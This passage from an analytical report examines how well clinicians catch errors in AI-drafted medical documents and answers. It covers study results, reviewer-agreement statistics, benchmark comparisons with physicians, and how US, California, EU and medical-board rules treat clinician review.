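The doctors withheld approval from only 8% of the AI summaries. Even if all of those had harm scores of 3 or higher, at least 18% of all the AI summaries must have both scored in that range and received approval. For the clinicians' summaries, the same calculation gives at least 15%. The minor changes might have removed the danger, for instance by adding a missing blood test. But the study didn't test whether a doctor would make the right change at the end of a shift. The assessors were reviewing old cases from 2022 and 2023, with no patients waiting for a bed.

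The AI may also have had an advantage because it wrote from the electronic record, and the doctors judged the summaries against that record. A clinician who had talked to the patient might include something true that nobody had entered in it. Half of the patients stayed three days or less, so the study provides little evidence about long, complicated admissions.

The Dutch study *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* evaluated an AI tool built into the record system of one academic hospital, using summaries from 16 departments. Scores clustered near the top of the scale, which may have hidden small differences between the AI's summaries and the physicians'.

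Unlike the Imperial study, a ten-week Stanford pilot gave 11 hospital physicians AI-drafted discharge summaries to use for patients they were discharging that day. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new draft for each patient every night, checked it against earlier notes and added citations. The physicians received the drafts by secure email and used them for 57% of 384 discharges.

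The clinicians also gave safety feedback on 100 unedited drafts. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. The omissions included plans for stable chronic conditions and doubts about the diagnosis. The clinicians judged that 88% of the drafts had no potential for harm. They flagged one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided that it posed no risk.

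The researchers point out that physicians could identify these omissions during review, but the researchers knew about the omissions only because physicians had identified them. The 25% therefore excludes any omission that every physician overlooked. The figures are a minimum for the errors in the drafts, and they can't be used to calculate what share of errors the physicians found.

The physicians also misjudged the time they saved. More than 65% thought the drafts saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured difference averaged 2.9 minutes and wasn't statistically significant. Their average exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20, although scores rose for two of the ten who answered the survey. Drafts may well make the work less tiring without making it faster. But if physicians can misjudge the time they save by this much, their impressions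 of how carefully they check the drafts may also be unreliable.

### What review adds to a draft

Some evidence strongly supports review. *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That reduction of nearly 90% is far better than most detection rates in experiments with language models.

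Speech recognition errors are probably easier to spot than a language model's, because a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, while a language model's wrong sentence usually does make sense. Omissions remain hard to spot. Careful editing also takes time. Clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes per note in one simulation described in the same review.

A hospital deciding whether to introduce AI drafts will want to compare reviewed drafts with what its clinicians write alone. Unaided clinicians make many mistakes, as the harm scores in the Imperial study show, so a reviewed draft can contain errors and still be an improvement. But this comparison doesn't show how much the review contributed, since the draft might have been just as good without it.

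A Korean study compared manually written notes, AI drafts, and AI drafts that physicians had edited. Six emergency physicians worked on 50 cases, and evaluators scored 300 notes of each type on a scale from 1 to 5. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the edited drafts were more complete than the manually written notes (4.23 against 4.03) and more correct (4.38 against 4.20). The edited drafts took a median of 32 seconds to produce, compared with 69.5 seconds for the manually written notes.

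But the edited drafts were slightly less complete than the unedited ones, which scored 4.34. The physicians may have cut unnecessary details, or they may have removed something useful, as some reviewers of g-AMIE's cases apparently did. Reviewers need to know why each item is in the draft before they delete it, and a citation next to the item would help.

In the pediatric trial, doctors improved the drafts by removing most of what the model had invented. The researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in either group, so there was no sign that reviewed drafts were more dangerous than ordinary documents, although a trial of that size couldn't rule out a small difference.

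### Why voluntary reports miss problems

Once a system is in routine use, hospitals often rely on clinicians to report bad answers, for example by clicking a thumbs-down button. A Belgian university hospital found that such reports dwindled. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that answers clinicians' questions from patients' records, local documents and medical literature. It runs on the hospital's own computers, inside the record system.

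| | Pilot | Hospital-wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 physicians | 1,028 |
| Duration | One month | Five months |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Conversations per month | 482 | 2,982 |
| Conversations per user per month | 17 | 3 |

Feedback fell after the pilot, and Yuksel concludes that routine use makes people less likely to report. If total reports fell while conversations rose about sixfold, reports per conversation fell by more than five-sixths. Pilot participants usually know that someone is interested in their opinion, while clinicians who join months later just want an answer.

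The number of error reports a hospital receives depends on how many wrong answers the assistant gives, what share of them clinicians notice, and what share of those they report. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 wrong answers in a month, and clinicians notice 30% of them and report 5% of those they notice. The hospital receives 15 reports. If it receives only five the next month, the assistant may have improved, or clinicians may have become less attentive or less willing to report. The hospital can't tell which from the count alone. It also gets no reports of the errors that nobody notices, which are the ones it most needs to know about.

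In one of the message pilots, clinicians gave fewer thumbs-down ratings after the developers changed the model's instructions, but they didn't use the drafts any more often. The drafts may have become less annoying without becoming more useful, or clinicians may have tired of rating them.

Yuksel recommends adding automated monitoring. A hospital could also have someone check a random sample of answers against the record every month, whether or not anyone had complained. The sample would include errors that the original reader missed, and its size wouldn't depend on clinicians' goodwill. The audit would take staff time, but a reviewer who knows its purpose is likely to check more carefully than one trying to answer a message.

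### How doctors say they check answers

In two interview studies, doctors described how they verify a model's answers. The studies mostly cover questions the doctors asked a chatbot themselves, not drafts that a hospital's system prepared for them.

For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 trainees in German general practice between March and June 2026. Eight of them used AI every day. The counts below show how many trainees mentioned each method, not how often they used it.

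| Method | Trainees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Comparing the answer with guidelines or standard references | 12 |
| Judging it by their own medical knowledge | 9 |
| Checking the sources that the AI gave | 6 |
| Questioning the AI further | 6 |
| Discarding the answer if a contradiction remained | 4 |

Comparison with a trusted reference is the best of these methods, because the reference doesn't share the model's mistakes. But Dreher and colleagues describe this category as a way of dealing with contradictions, so at least some of the trainees seem to open the guideline only after something looks wrong. A plausible error, like the wrong abbreviations in the pediatric trial, wouldn't prompt them to check.

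Questioning the model further is a much weaker check. A model may repeat its error or change its answer because the doctor objects, and in the tests with misleading notes, models often adopted a clinician's mistakes. Several trainees had noticed that the AI sounded certain and acknowledged errors only when someone contradicted it. Twelve of the 17 trainees had seen it produce false or contradictory information, including invented references.

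The 15 American and Dutch doctors in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described similar habits of rereading the text, challenging the model with more questions and relying on knowledge or gut feeling. One said, "It looks right. I can use this one." Another always rereads messages that ChatGPT has polished, because a change of style can accidentally change the meaning. Rereading is useful when the doctor wrote the original and knows what it should say. The same doctor worried that people would miss bad recommendations once accepting recommendations became routine.

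Almost all of these methods start from the answer on the screen, and none of the trainees' five involves checking the patient's record for something the answer left out. A doctor who used all five could still overlook the CT scan in the metformin example.

General practice may make checking harder. Seven of the German trainees thought general practitioners were especially easy to influence, because the field is broad and they often have no colleague nearby to ask. Nine used AI to confirm an assessment they had already made, and one described "a false sense of security" when its output matched their own idea.

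Nine also relied on their own expertise to filter the answers, and some would ask only about things they could judge. Limiting questions this way is cautious, but it excludes many of the cases where a doctor most needs help. One trainee said that noticing a wrong answer requires "a certain amount of knowledge".

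## When reviewers disagree, or the model knows more than they do

To count the errors a reviewer misses, researchers must know which answers are wrong. They usually find out by asking other clinicians, who often disagree. On some tests, models now also write better answers than the physicians who would have to approve them.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict, is misleading when errors are rare. If two doctors review the same 100 answers and each flags six as unsafe, but they flag different answers, their agreement is 88% even though they never flagged the same answer.

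| | Doctor B approves | Doctor B flags |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A approves | 89 | 5 |
| Doctor A flags | 5 | 1 |

They agree on 90 answers, or 90%. But of the 11 answers that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only one.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If each doctor had flagged six answers at random, both would approve 88.36% of the answers (0.94 × 0.94) and both would flag 0.36% (0.06 × 0.06), so they would agree 88.72% of the time. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872)/(1 − 0.8872), or 0.11, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each doctor had flagged 50 answers and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

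The same problem occurs in real studies. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, two raters gave identical clinical scores to 98.2% of 110 chatbot answers, but kappa was 0.491. Its 95% confidence interval ran from just below 0 to 1 because kappa depended on just two disagreements. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, evaluators put every answer in the same category for diagnosis, so chance agreement was 100% and the kappa formula divided by zero. When errors are rare, the counts in a table like the one above are more informative than percent agreement or kappa.

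### How often clinicians agree about medical answers

In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI tools that tell patients how urgently they need care, two clinicians scored 13 qualities from 1 to 6. Their scores were identical 48.7% of the time and within one point 88.8% of the time. They agreed most about medical jargon (90.0% identical scores) and much less about the safety of the advice (37.5%) and the accuracy of the diagnosis (25.0%).

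Agreement within one point is easy to reach by chance. Two people who picked 4, 5 or 6 at random would come within one point of each other 78% of the time, and the clinicians did so 77.5% of the time on diagnosis.

Reviewers can agree much more closely when a document settles the question. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers rated answers to questions drawn from one German cancer guideline. For accuracy, their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical ratings, was 0.959 for the average of the three reviewers and would have been about 0.89 for a single reviewer. In *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support*, raters assessed answers about patient cases instead. They gave the same total score to 43.6% of 165 answers and differed by two points or more on 27.9%.

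The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed the resulting 60,896 judgments and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

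Physicians marked criteria as met 77.0% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance. They actually agreed on 77.5%, which gives a kappa a little under 0.4. OpenAI's figure for agreement between physicians is lower, at 55% to 75%, apparently because it is an F1 score that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight.

Unusually strict or lenient doctors accounted for little of the disagreement. Dropping the votes of the seven most extreme graders reduced it by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion explained 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

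Physicians disagreed most often when the question lacked context or was ambiguous (28.0% of cases). They disagreed about as often when medicine had no settled answer (13.4%) as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Giving reviewers the patient's record might therefore reduce disagreement, though these categories explained only about 3% of it. Some of the rest may arise because individual doctors are inconsistent. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

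A hospital can't easily send only the contentious answers to a second reviewer. Borgohain and Mariathas used features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion to predict when reviewers would disagree, and did only slightly better than guessing.

Disagreements about single criteria add up to differences in overall scores. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians graded the same answer to each of 78 questions. Their overall scores for an answer differed by an average of 23.5 points out of 100.

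### Rules for settling disagreement

Researchers need one verdict per answer, so they set a rule for resolving disagreements. In *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson's disease tasks*, a third specialist decided. In *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions*, the team used consensus or adjudication. BRIE's developers kept a relevant pair if at least one reviewer found nothing wrong with it.

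The rule for resolving disagreements can matter as much as the reviewers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and each reviewer independently objects to 60% of the faulty answers and 10% of the sound ones.

| Rule for approval | Faulty answers approved | Sound answers rejected | Share of approved answers that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer approves | 40 | 90 | 4.7% |
| At least one of two approves | 64 | 9 | 6.7% |
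| Both of two approve | 16 | 171 | 2.1% |
| Majority of three approves | 35 | 25 | 3.9% |

The same reviewers could therefore produce a "verified" collection with 2.1% or 6.7% faulty answers, depending on the rule. Having a third reviewer read only the answers on which the first two disagree gives the same result as a majority of three, but the third reviewer reads only 210 of the 1,000 answers. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the rules' results would differ less in practice.

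A majority vote works badly for errors that most reviewers miss. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, physicians caught about a third of the errors in draft messages. If three such physicians voted independently, the majority would catch only 26%, fewer than one physician alone. If any objection were enough to hold back an answer, they would catch 70%. For dangerous errors, someone should therefore look the matter up whenever a reviewer objects, rather than put it to a vote.

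In a discussion, unlike a vote, a reviewer who has noticed the CT scan can show it to the others. But a senior doctor can also talk a junior one out of a correct objection. If reviewers talk until they agree, they will always report full consensus, so readers learn little from it about how clear the answer was. The varicose veins researchers sensibly measured agreement before the discussion.

Averaging reviewers' scores hides objections. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions* used the mean of two dentists' scores, so an answer that one dentist rates 5 and the other rates 1 gets the same score as an answer both rate 3.

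Scores also change when a benchmark keeps only the criteria that physicians agree on. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full HealthBench but 88.7% on a version limited to criteria validated by two or more physicians. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 67.2% and 95.7%. The agreed criteria are also more general, so the two versions partly test different things. Still, a company could quote either score as its model's performance "by physicians' standards".

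### Models that outscore physicians

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians' edits raised the HealthBench scores of models from September 2024. By April 2025, newer models' unedited answers scored higher than physicians did.

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, tests answers to clinicians' questions using 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations. About a third of the cases come from doctors who were trying to expose models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch, including one for physicians who had unlimited time and web access. The last two rows come from *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) and *Cura 1T* (2026), in which developers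 tested their own systems.

| | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| MDIA, several agents built on Gemini | 62.7 |
| Cura 1T | 66.2 |

The newest general models do about as well without special medical tools. *InclusionMed* (2026), published in November, ran every case eight times per model. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 on treatment, 67.7 on diagnosis and assessment, and at least 61.4 in the other three kinds of clinical work. The physicians scored 43.7 under different test conditions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

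Models also do better than clinicians on less extreme questions. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians compared models' answers to representative health conversations with answers that other physicians had written without AI. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher on every criterion and found that it missed fewer warning signs. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, clinicians' answers had an 11% chance of a high rating for including all critical information, while the chance was more than 90% for each of five models. The clinicians may have known more than they wrote down, but patients can't act on information that is left out of an answer.

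### What a rubric score leaves out

The HealthBench Professional grader adds up the points an answer earns, subtracts penalties and divides by the points available, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were right. Suppose a rubric for the metformin question gave five points for the dose, five for stopping the drug before the scan, three for side effects to watch for and two for clear wording. An answer that didn't mention stopping the drug could score 10 out of 15, the same as a much safer answer that covered only the dose and stopping the drug before the scan.

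The physicians who write the criteria can also be wrong. *Position* (2026) compared the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional with the relevant guidelines, using a model and manual checks. The guidelines supported 881 of the criteria, didn't mention 67 and contradicted 28. For the other nine, they described a lack of evidence or consensus. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for weighting each point by hand without explaining why one matters more than another.

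Technical choices also affect the scores. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco had two models grade the same version of their system, GPT-5.4 gave it 61.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 67.7. In another test, sending the system the whole conversation instead of only the user's last message raised its score by five to six points. Both effects are larger than GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead over physicians at launch, but too small to explain the lead of the best systems.

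Developers can also train a model specifically to score well on the test. Cura 1T's developers trained their model on the kinds of rubric points it had been omitting. A first attempt raised its score from 50.3 to 60.1, but the answers that got worse lost an average of 25 points. The developers discarded that version despite its higher total score.

The physicians' score of 43.7 on HealthBench Professional measures how well they write answers. Its most important limitation for this report is that it doesn't measure how well they review them. A doctor who would forget the rule on contrast dye when writing an answer might recognize it in a draft, or might approve a draft without it. The experiments with planted errors do test review, and their low detection rates give little reason to think that doctors are much better at judging answers than at writing them.

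Those detection rates also affect how to read approval figures. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tested 6,924 conversations for the company and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If the doctors noticed only a third of the faulty responses, the true failure rate would be about 1.2% instead of 0.4%.

### When editing makes a draft worse

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the South Korean study in which edited notes scored below the raw drafts on completeness. The team took a small model, Llama 3 8B, and trained it further on medical text and the hospital's discharge notes. The six physicians edited its drafts an hour after writing their own notes for the same cases, and the three raters didn't know who had written which version.

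| | Written by hand | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The emergency physicians' edits made the drafts shorter, slightly less complete and slightly less correct, and no more useful overall. In cases that involved another specialty, the raters found the unedited drafts more useful. Perhaps the physicians cut details that a specialist would have recognized as important.

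The loss is small and uncertain. The raters agreed poorly on correctness, with an intraclass correlation of 0.39 even for the average of all three raters' scores. They had seen each unedited draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes. When Song and colleagues counted only the ratings from the first viewing, the differences in completeness and correctness were no longer significant.

Average scores also hide rare, serious errors. One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. Raising one note's correctness score from 1 to 5 adds only 0.08 to the average of 50 notes, so a few clumsy edits elsewhere could cancel out the gain from removing an invented treatment.

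Song and colleagues found omissions in six drafts. In 58% of the corresponding handwritten notes, physicians had left out the same item, which the researchers take as a sign that the items weren't critical. The overlap could equally mean that physicians and the model overlook the same things. The team compared these omissions only with the handwritten notes, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers restored the missing items.

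### Should a weaker judge still review?

One argument against review is that it can introduce more errors than it removes when the model is already accurate. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, review fixes 10 answers in 100 and spoils 4. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, review fixes 2.5 and spoils almost 5. The break-even point is an error rate of about 9%, and as models improve, they will fall below it on more kinds of question. Something like this may already have happened with g-AMIE, where reviewers' edits made the diagnoses worse more often than better.

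This calculation treats all mistakes as equal. Even at a 5% error rate, review would be worthwhile if the errors it fixed were at least twice as harmful as those it introduced. Removing a mention of a treatment that never happened probably does more good than cutting a useful detail does harm. But nobody has shown that reviewers' corrections generally matter more than the errors they introduce, and a hospital would need to measure both.

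Defenders of review can also argue that a clinician may know things about the patient that the model doesn't. When a model outscores physicians on a written case, both have the same information. In a clinic, the doctor may also know that a patient on metformin canceled this morning's scan, or that he takes half the prescribed dose. This advantage will shrink as hospitals connect models to their records, but some important information is never recorded.

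Value judgments are harder to delegate. The FDA and the 2022 consensus disagree about starting metformin at an eGFR of 38, and a better model can't resolve that disagreement. One patient may accept a small risk to avoid injections while another may not, and a clinician can ask which they prefer. But this is a better argument for talking with the patient than for having a doctor review the text alone, since that doctor may substitute their own preferences.

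Accountability is a reason to make a named person responsible for the answer, since a patient can question them and a licensing board can discipline them. But accountability alone doesn't help catch errors, because a doctor who signs an answer they can't judge accepts the blame for an error without making it less likely.

These arguments support giving reviewers a narrower job. They could correct facts about the patient freely, because they often know more about those than the model does. To change the medical content, they would have to give a source or a reason, and the revised claim would go back through the automated checks. If a reviewer suspected an error but couldn't find a source, a specialist would look at the answer before anyone used it. This process would delay some correct edits, and it would need to be tested against ordinary review. The test would have to count answers that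 reviewers made worse as carefully as those they corrected.

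## What regulators expect of clinician review

Regulators already include clinician review in their rules. In the United States, some software is exempt from device regulation if a professional can check the basis for its advice. In California, a clinic can leave an AI disclaimer off a message that a clinician has read. Rules like these could require that clinicians are able to review an answer, that they do review it, or that their review catches errors. Only the third requirement would protect the man on metformin if a reviewer read the whole answer but didn't think of his scan.

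### The US exemption for software a professional can check

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed decision-support software that meets four criteria from the legal definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current, nonbinding interpretation of those criteria. This guidance is dated January 29 and replaced a version from earlier that month. The table applies the criteria to a tool that answers a doctor's question about metformin.

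| The software must | The metformin tool |
|---|---|
| Not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing | Passes, because the FDA treats a single lab result as ordinary medical information |
| Display or analyze medical information, such as records and guidelines | Passes if its sources are well established |
| Support a health professional's decision or recommend options | Passes if it offers options, but may fail if it gives one instruction |
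| Let the professional independently review the basis of the advice, so as not to rely primarily on the software | Depends on what the tool shows the doctor |

The fourth criterion makes traceability a legal condition. The FDA recommends that the software identify its sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version. The software should also show which patient facts it used and flag any expected information that was missing. The developer should explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies.

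The FDA gives the example of a tool that ranks treatments for depression using published studies. It still counts as a device because doctors can't open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. By that standard, a short quotation without access to the full source might not be enough.

### Applying the test to generative tools

The FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software has no separate rules for generative AI. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. Developers therefore have to work out for themselves how the general test applies to language models.

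The FDA says it would still regulate a tool that made a specific diagnostic recommendation from information nobody could trace to well-understood and accepted sources. A model that answers from its training alone will therefore probably have trouble qualifying for an exemption. A tool that writes from a closed collection of guidelines is more likely to qualify, provided its claims actually come from the collection.

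The FDA also wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. A language model's own explanation is unreliable evidence of how it reached its answer. The guidance lets developers use other approaches that enable independent review, so a developer could argue that providing quotations and patient data is enough. It isn't clear whether the FDA would agree.

The third criterion also affects how a tool should word its answers. Software that gives a specific treatment directive normally fails it, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. An instruction to cut metformin to 1,000 mg might not qualify for this exception, because the FDA's own metformin advice leaves the doctor to weigh whether to continue the drug at all.

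Software that drafts text for patients is harder to classify. Software that advises patients directly is a device. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that helps a professional assemble discharge papers, but not one that drafts replies to patients' messages.

Urgent decisions fall outside the exemption because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA says automation bias can make people follow wrong advice or fail to act because nothing prompted them, and urgency makes this bias worse. Covington notes that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. The trial in Pakistan suggests that more time may not be enough.

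The exemption doesn't require evidence that review works, or even that it takes place. Under the statute, the developer must intend the software to enable review. The validation studies that the FDA wants developers to describe measure the software's accuracy, not a doctor's ability to notice its mistakes. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Developers could easily plant errors in such a test and report how many the intended users caught, but the FDA doesn't ask them to.

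The agency may expect more of generative tools that are still regulated as devices. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) invited comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency's paper contains 26 questions but proposes no change in policy. The FDA suggests grading software partly by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. Comments closed on October 19, and the January guidance still applies for now.

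### California's disclaimer and its exception

California regulates AI-generated messages to patients instead of the software that produces them. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Since January 1, 2025, these messages have had to include a disclaimer that AI generated them and instructions for contacting a human. The disclaimer must appear at the start of an email and throughout an online chat, as Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024) explains. Messages about appointments or bills don't need the disclaimer.

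Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The exemption makes some sense, because patients who saw the same warning on every message would probably start to ignore it, and a message that a doctor has rewritten is largely the doctor's own.

But the law doesn't specify what the reviewer must compare the message with, how long review should take or what record the clinic must keep. A doctor who checks the dose against the patient's chart and one who glances at the text before clicking "send" could both claim the exception. In California, the faulty drafts that physicians missed in Biro and colleagues' simulation could have been sent to patients with no sign that AI had written them.

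AB 3030 therefore requires review if the clinic wants to omit the disclaimer, but it doesn't require evidence that the review works. According to LexBlog, the state's medical boards can act against physicians who break the law, but the law doesn't directly regulate what the messages say. An investigator would need an audit trail even to establish that someone had opened a particular draft.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

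The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal that a developer could try to meet with an on-screen warning or a training course, although training didn't stop flawed advice from misleading the physicians in Pakistan. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should regulate the risk directly instead of only requiring awareness. They also argue that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address causes in a system's design and the setting where people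 use it. A well-designed screen may not help if a hospital gives doctors only 30 seconds to review each draft.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. It has no such rule for medical advice.

Of the rules discussed here, Article 14 comes closest to requiring review that works, because it says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". It doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require a test with planted errors, but technical standards could add such requirements.

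### Which medical systems the AI Act covers, and when

An AI medical device is high-risk under the act if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Software intended to guide diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment. The act separately lists systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. A general chatbot that its developer doesn't offer for medical purposes would probably fall outside these categories, even if doctors use it every day.

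The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed these dates to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI in products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by the end of July.

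The amendments exempted machinery, but not medical devices, from direct application of the act. But they let the Commission limit the act's requirements where device law already has similar ones.

Article 14 may change again for medical devices before it takes effect. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the device regulations the main rules for medical AI. A specialist quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, said this would effectively move the AI Act's requirements into those regulations. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal in a vote on December 3, 2026, but it isn't law yet. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organizations that have a commercial interest in carrying out independent inspections, warned that fewer such inspections and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

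### The doctor's responsibility under medical board policy

State medical boards license American doctors and can discipline them. In April 2024, the boards' national organization, the Federation of State Medical Boards, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a policy that holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. Under the policy, boards should apply more scrutiny as a tool's work gets closer to practicing medicine.

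The policy is advice to the boards, but they can use it in their own rules. The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025) cites it and lists possible penalties ranging from a letter of concern to loss of a license.

Under the FSMB policy, a physician who follows an AI's recommendation should be prepared to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the recommendation should document the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient comes to harm. If disagreeing with the software takes more paperwork than agreeing with it, this policy could make busy doctors more likely to agree.

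Under the policy, physicians may use tools that nobody can fully explain, but they should offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output. With a language model, that interpretation may be little more than a guess. It would be more useful to ask which sources the physician opened and whether the recommendation suited the patient.

Physicians must also review AI-written records for accuracy. Under the policy, hospitals should give them education and reports on each tool's performance, but there is no provision for measuring what share of errors physicians catch. The policy requires review and a rationale, but not evidence that the review catches errors.

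In May 2026, the FSMB (2026) announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards, particularly on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision. The workgroup's tasks include assessing the 2024 policy and research on clinical safety.

### Is it fair to hold the doctor responsible?

The case for the FSMB's position is that the doctor makes the decision and can talk to the patient, look at the record, reject the answer or refuse to use the tool. Boards already hold doctors responsible for how they use other tools. If AI were an exception, a careless doctor could blame the software.

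This argument also underlies the federal exemption. Law360 quotes the lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson, who explains that Congress saw no need to regulate such software because the decision remained "firmly the physician's". The FDA could therefore leave the software unregulated, and the state boards would supervise the doctor.

That arrangement protects patients only if doctors can find the errors. Ashoo accepts that the FSMB's expectation made sense in 2024 but argues that research since then has undermined it. Reviewers in the text-checking experiments missed most of the errors. Penalizing a doctor for missing an error that most careful colleagues would also have missed assigns blame but does little to make future patients safer.

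Exempt decision-support software is also not fully comparable to other tools, such as lab tests. A doctor can't check the chemistry behind a potassium result, but the FDA regulates the software that calculates it. With exempt software, the doctor's review partly replaces that regulation, so the doctor has more responsibility for checking the software and can be less sure that anyone else has tested it.

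In comments to the FDA in October 2026, provider groups similarly argued that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have an interest in shifting liability away from their members, but a developer can test thousands of answers and correct a fault for every user at once, while a doctor sees one answer at a time. According to JD Supra, it remains unsettled whether a developer is liable when a doctor relies on its tool.

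Making developers responsible for everything would also create problems, because a developer can't know that a patient takes half the prescribed dose unless someone records it, and can't stop a doctor from approving drafts without reading them.

Dividing responsibility according to who could have prevented the error would be fairer. If the metformin tool cited a guideline for a dose that the guideline didn't contain, the developer should be responsible, because software can check for that before release. If the tool displayed the CT scan and the rule on contrast dye, and the doctor signed without reading them, the doctor should be responsible for the result. If the hospital allowed only 30 seconds for the review, it should share the blame. Many cases would be less clear. To judge them, a board would need to know how often competent doctors catch that kind of error under the same conditions,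 but none of the rules described here requires anyone to find that out.

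## Calculating what a combined pipeline can guarantee

A hospital can measure how often its own clinicians catch errors, and it needs that figure to work out how many errors its whole pipeline lets through. The running example in this section, including its 10,000 answers and its error rates, is hypothetical.

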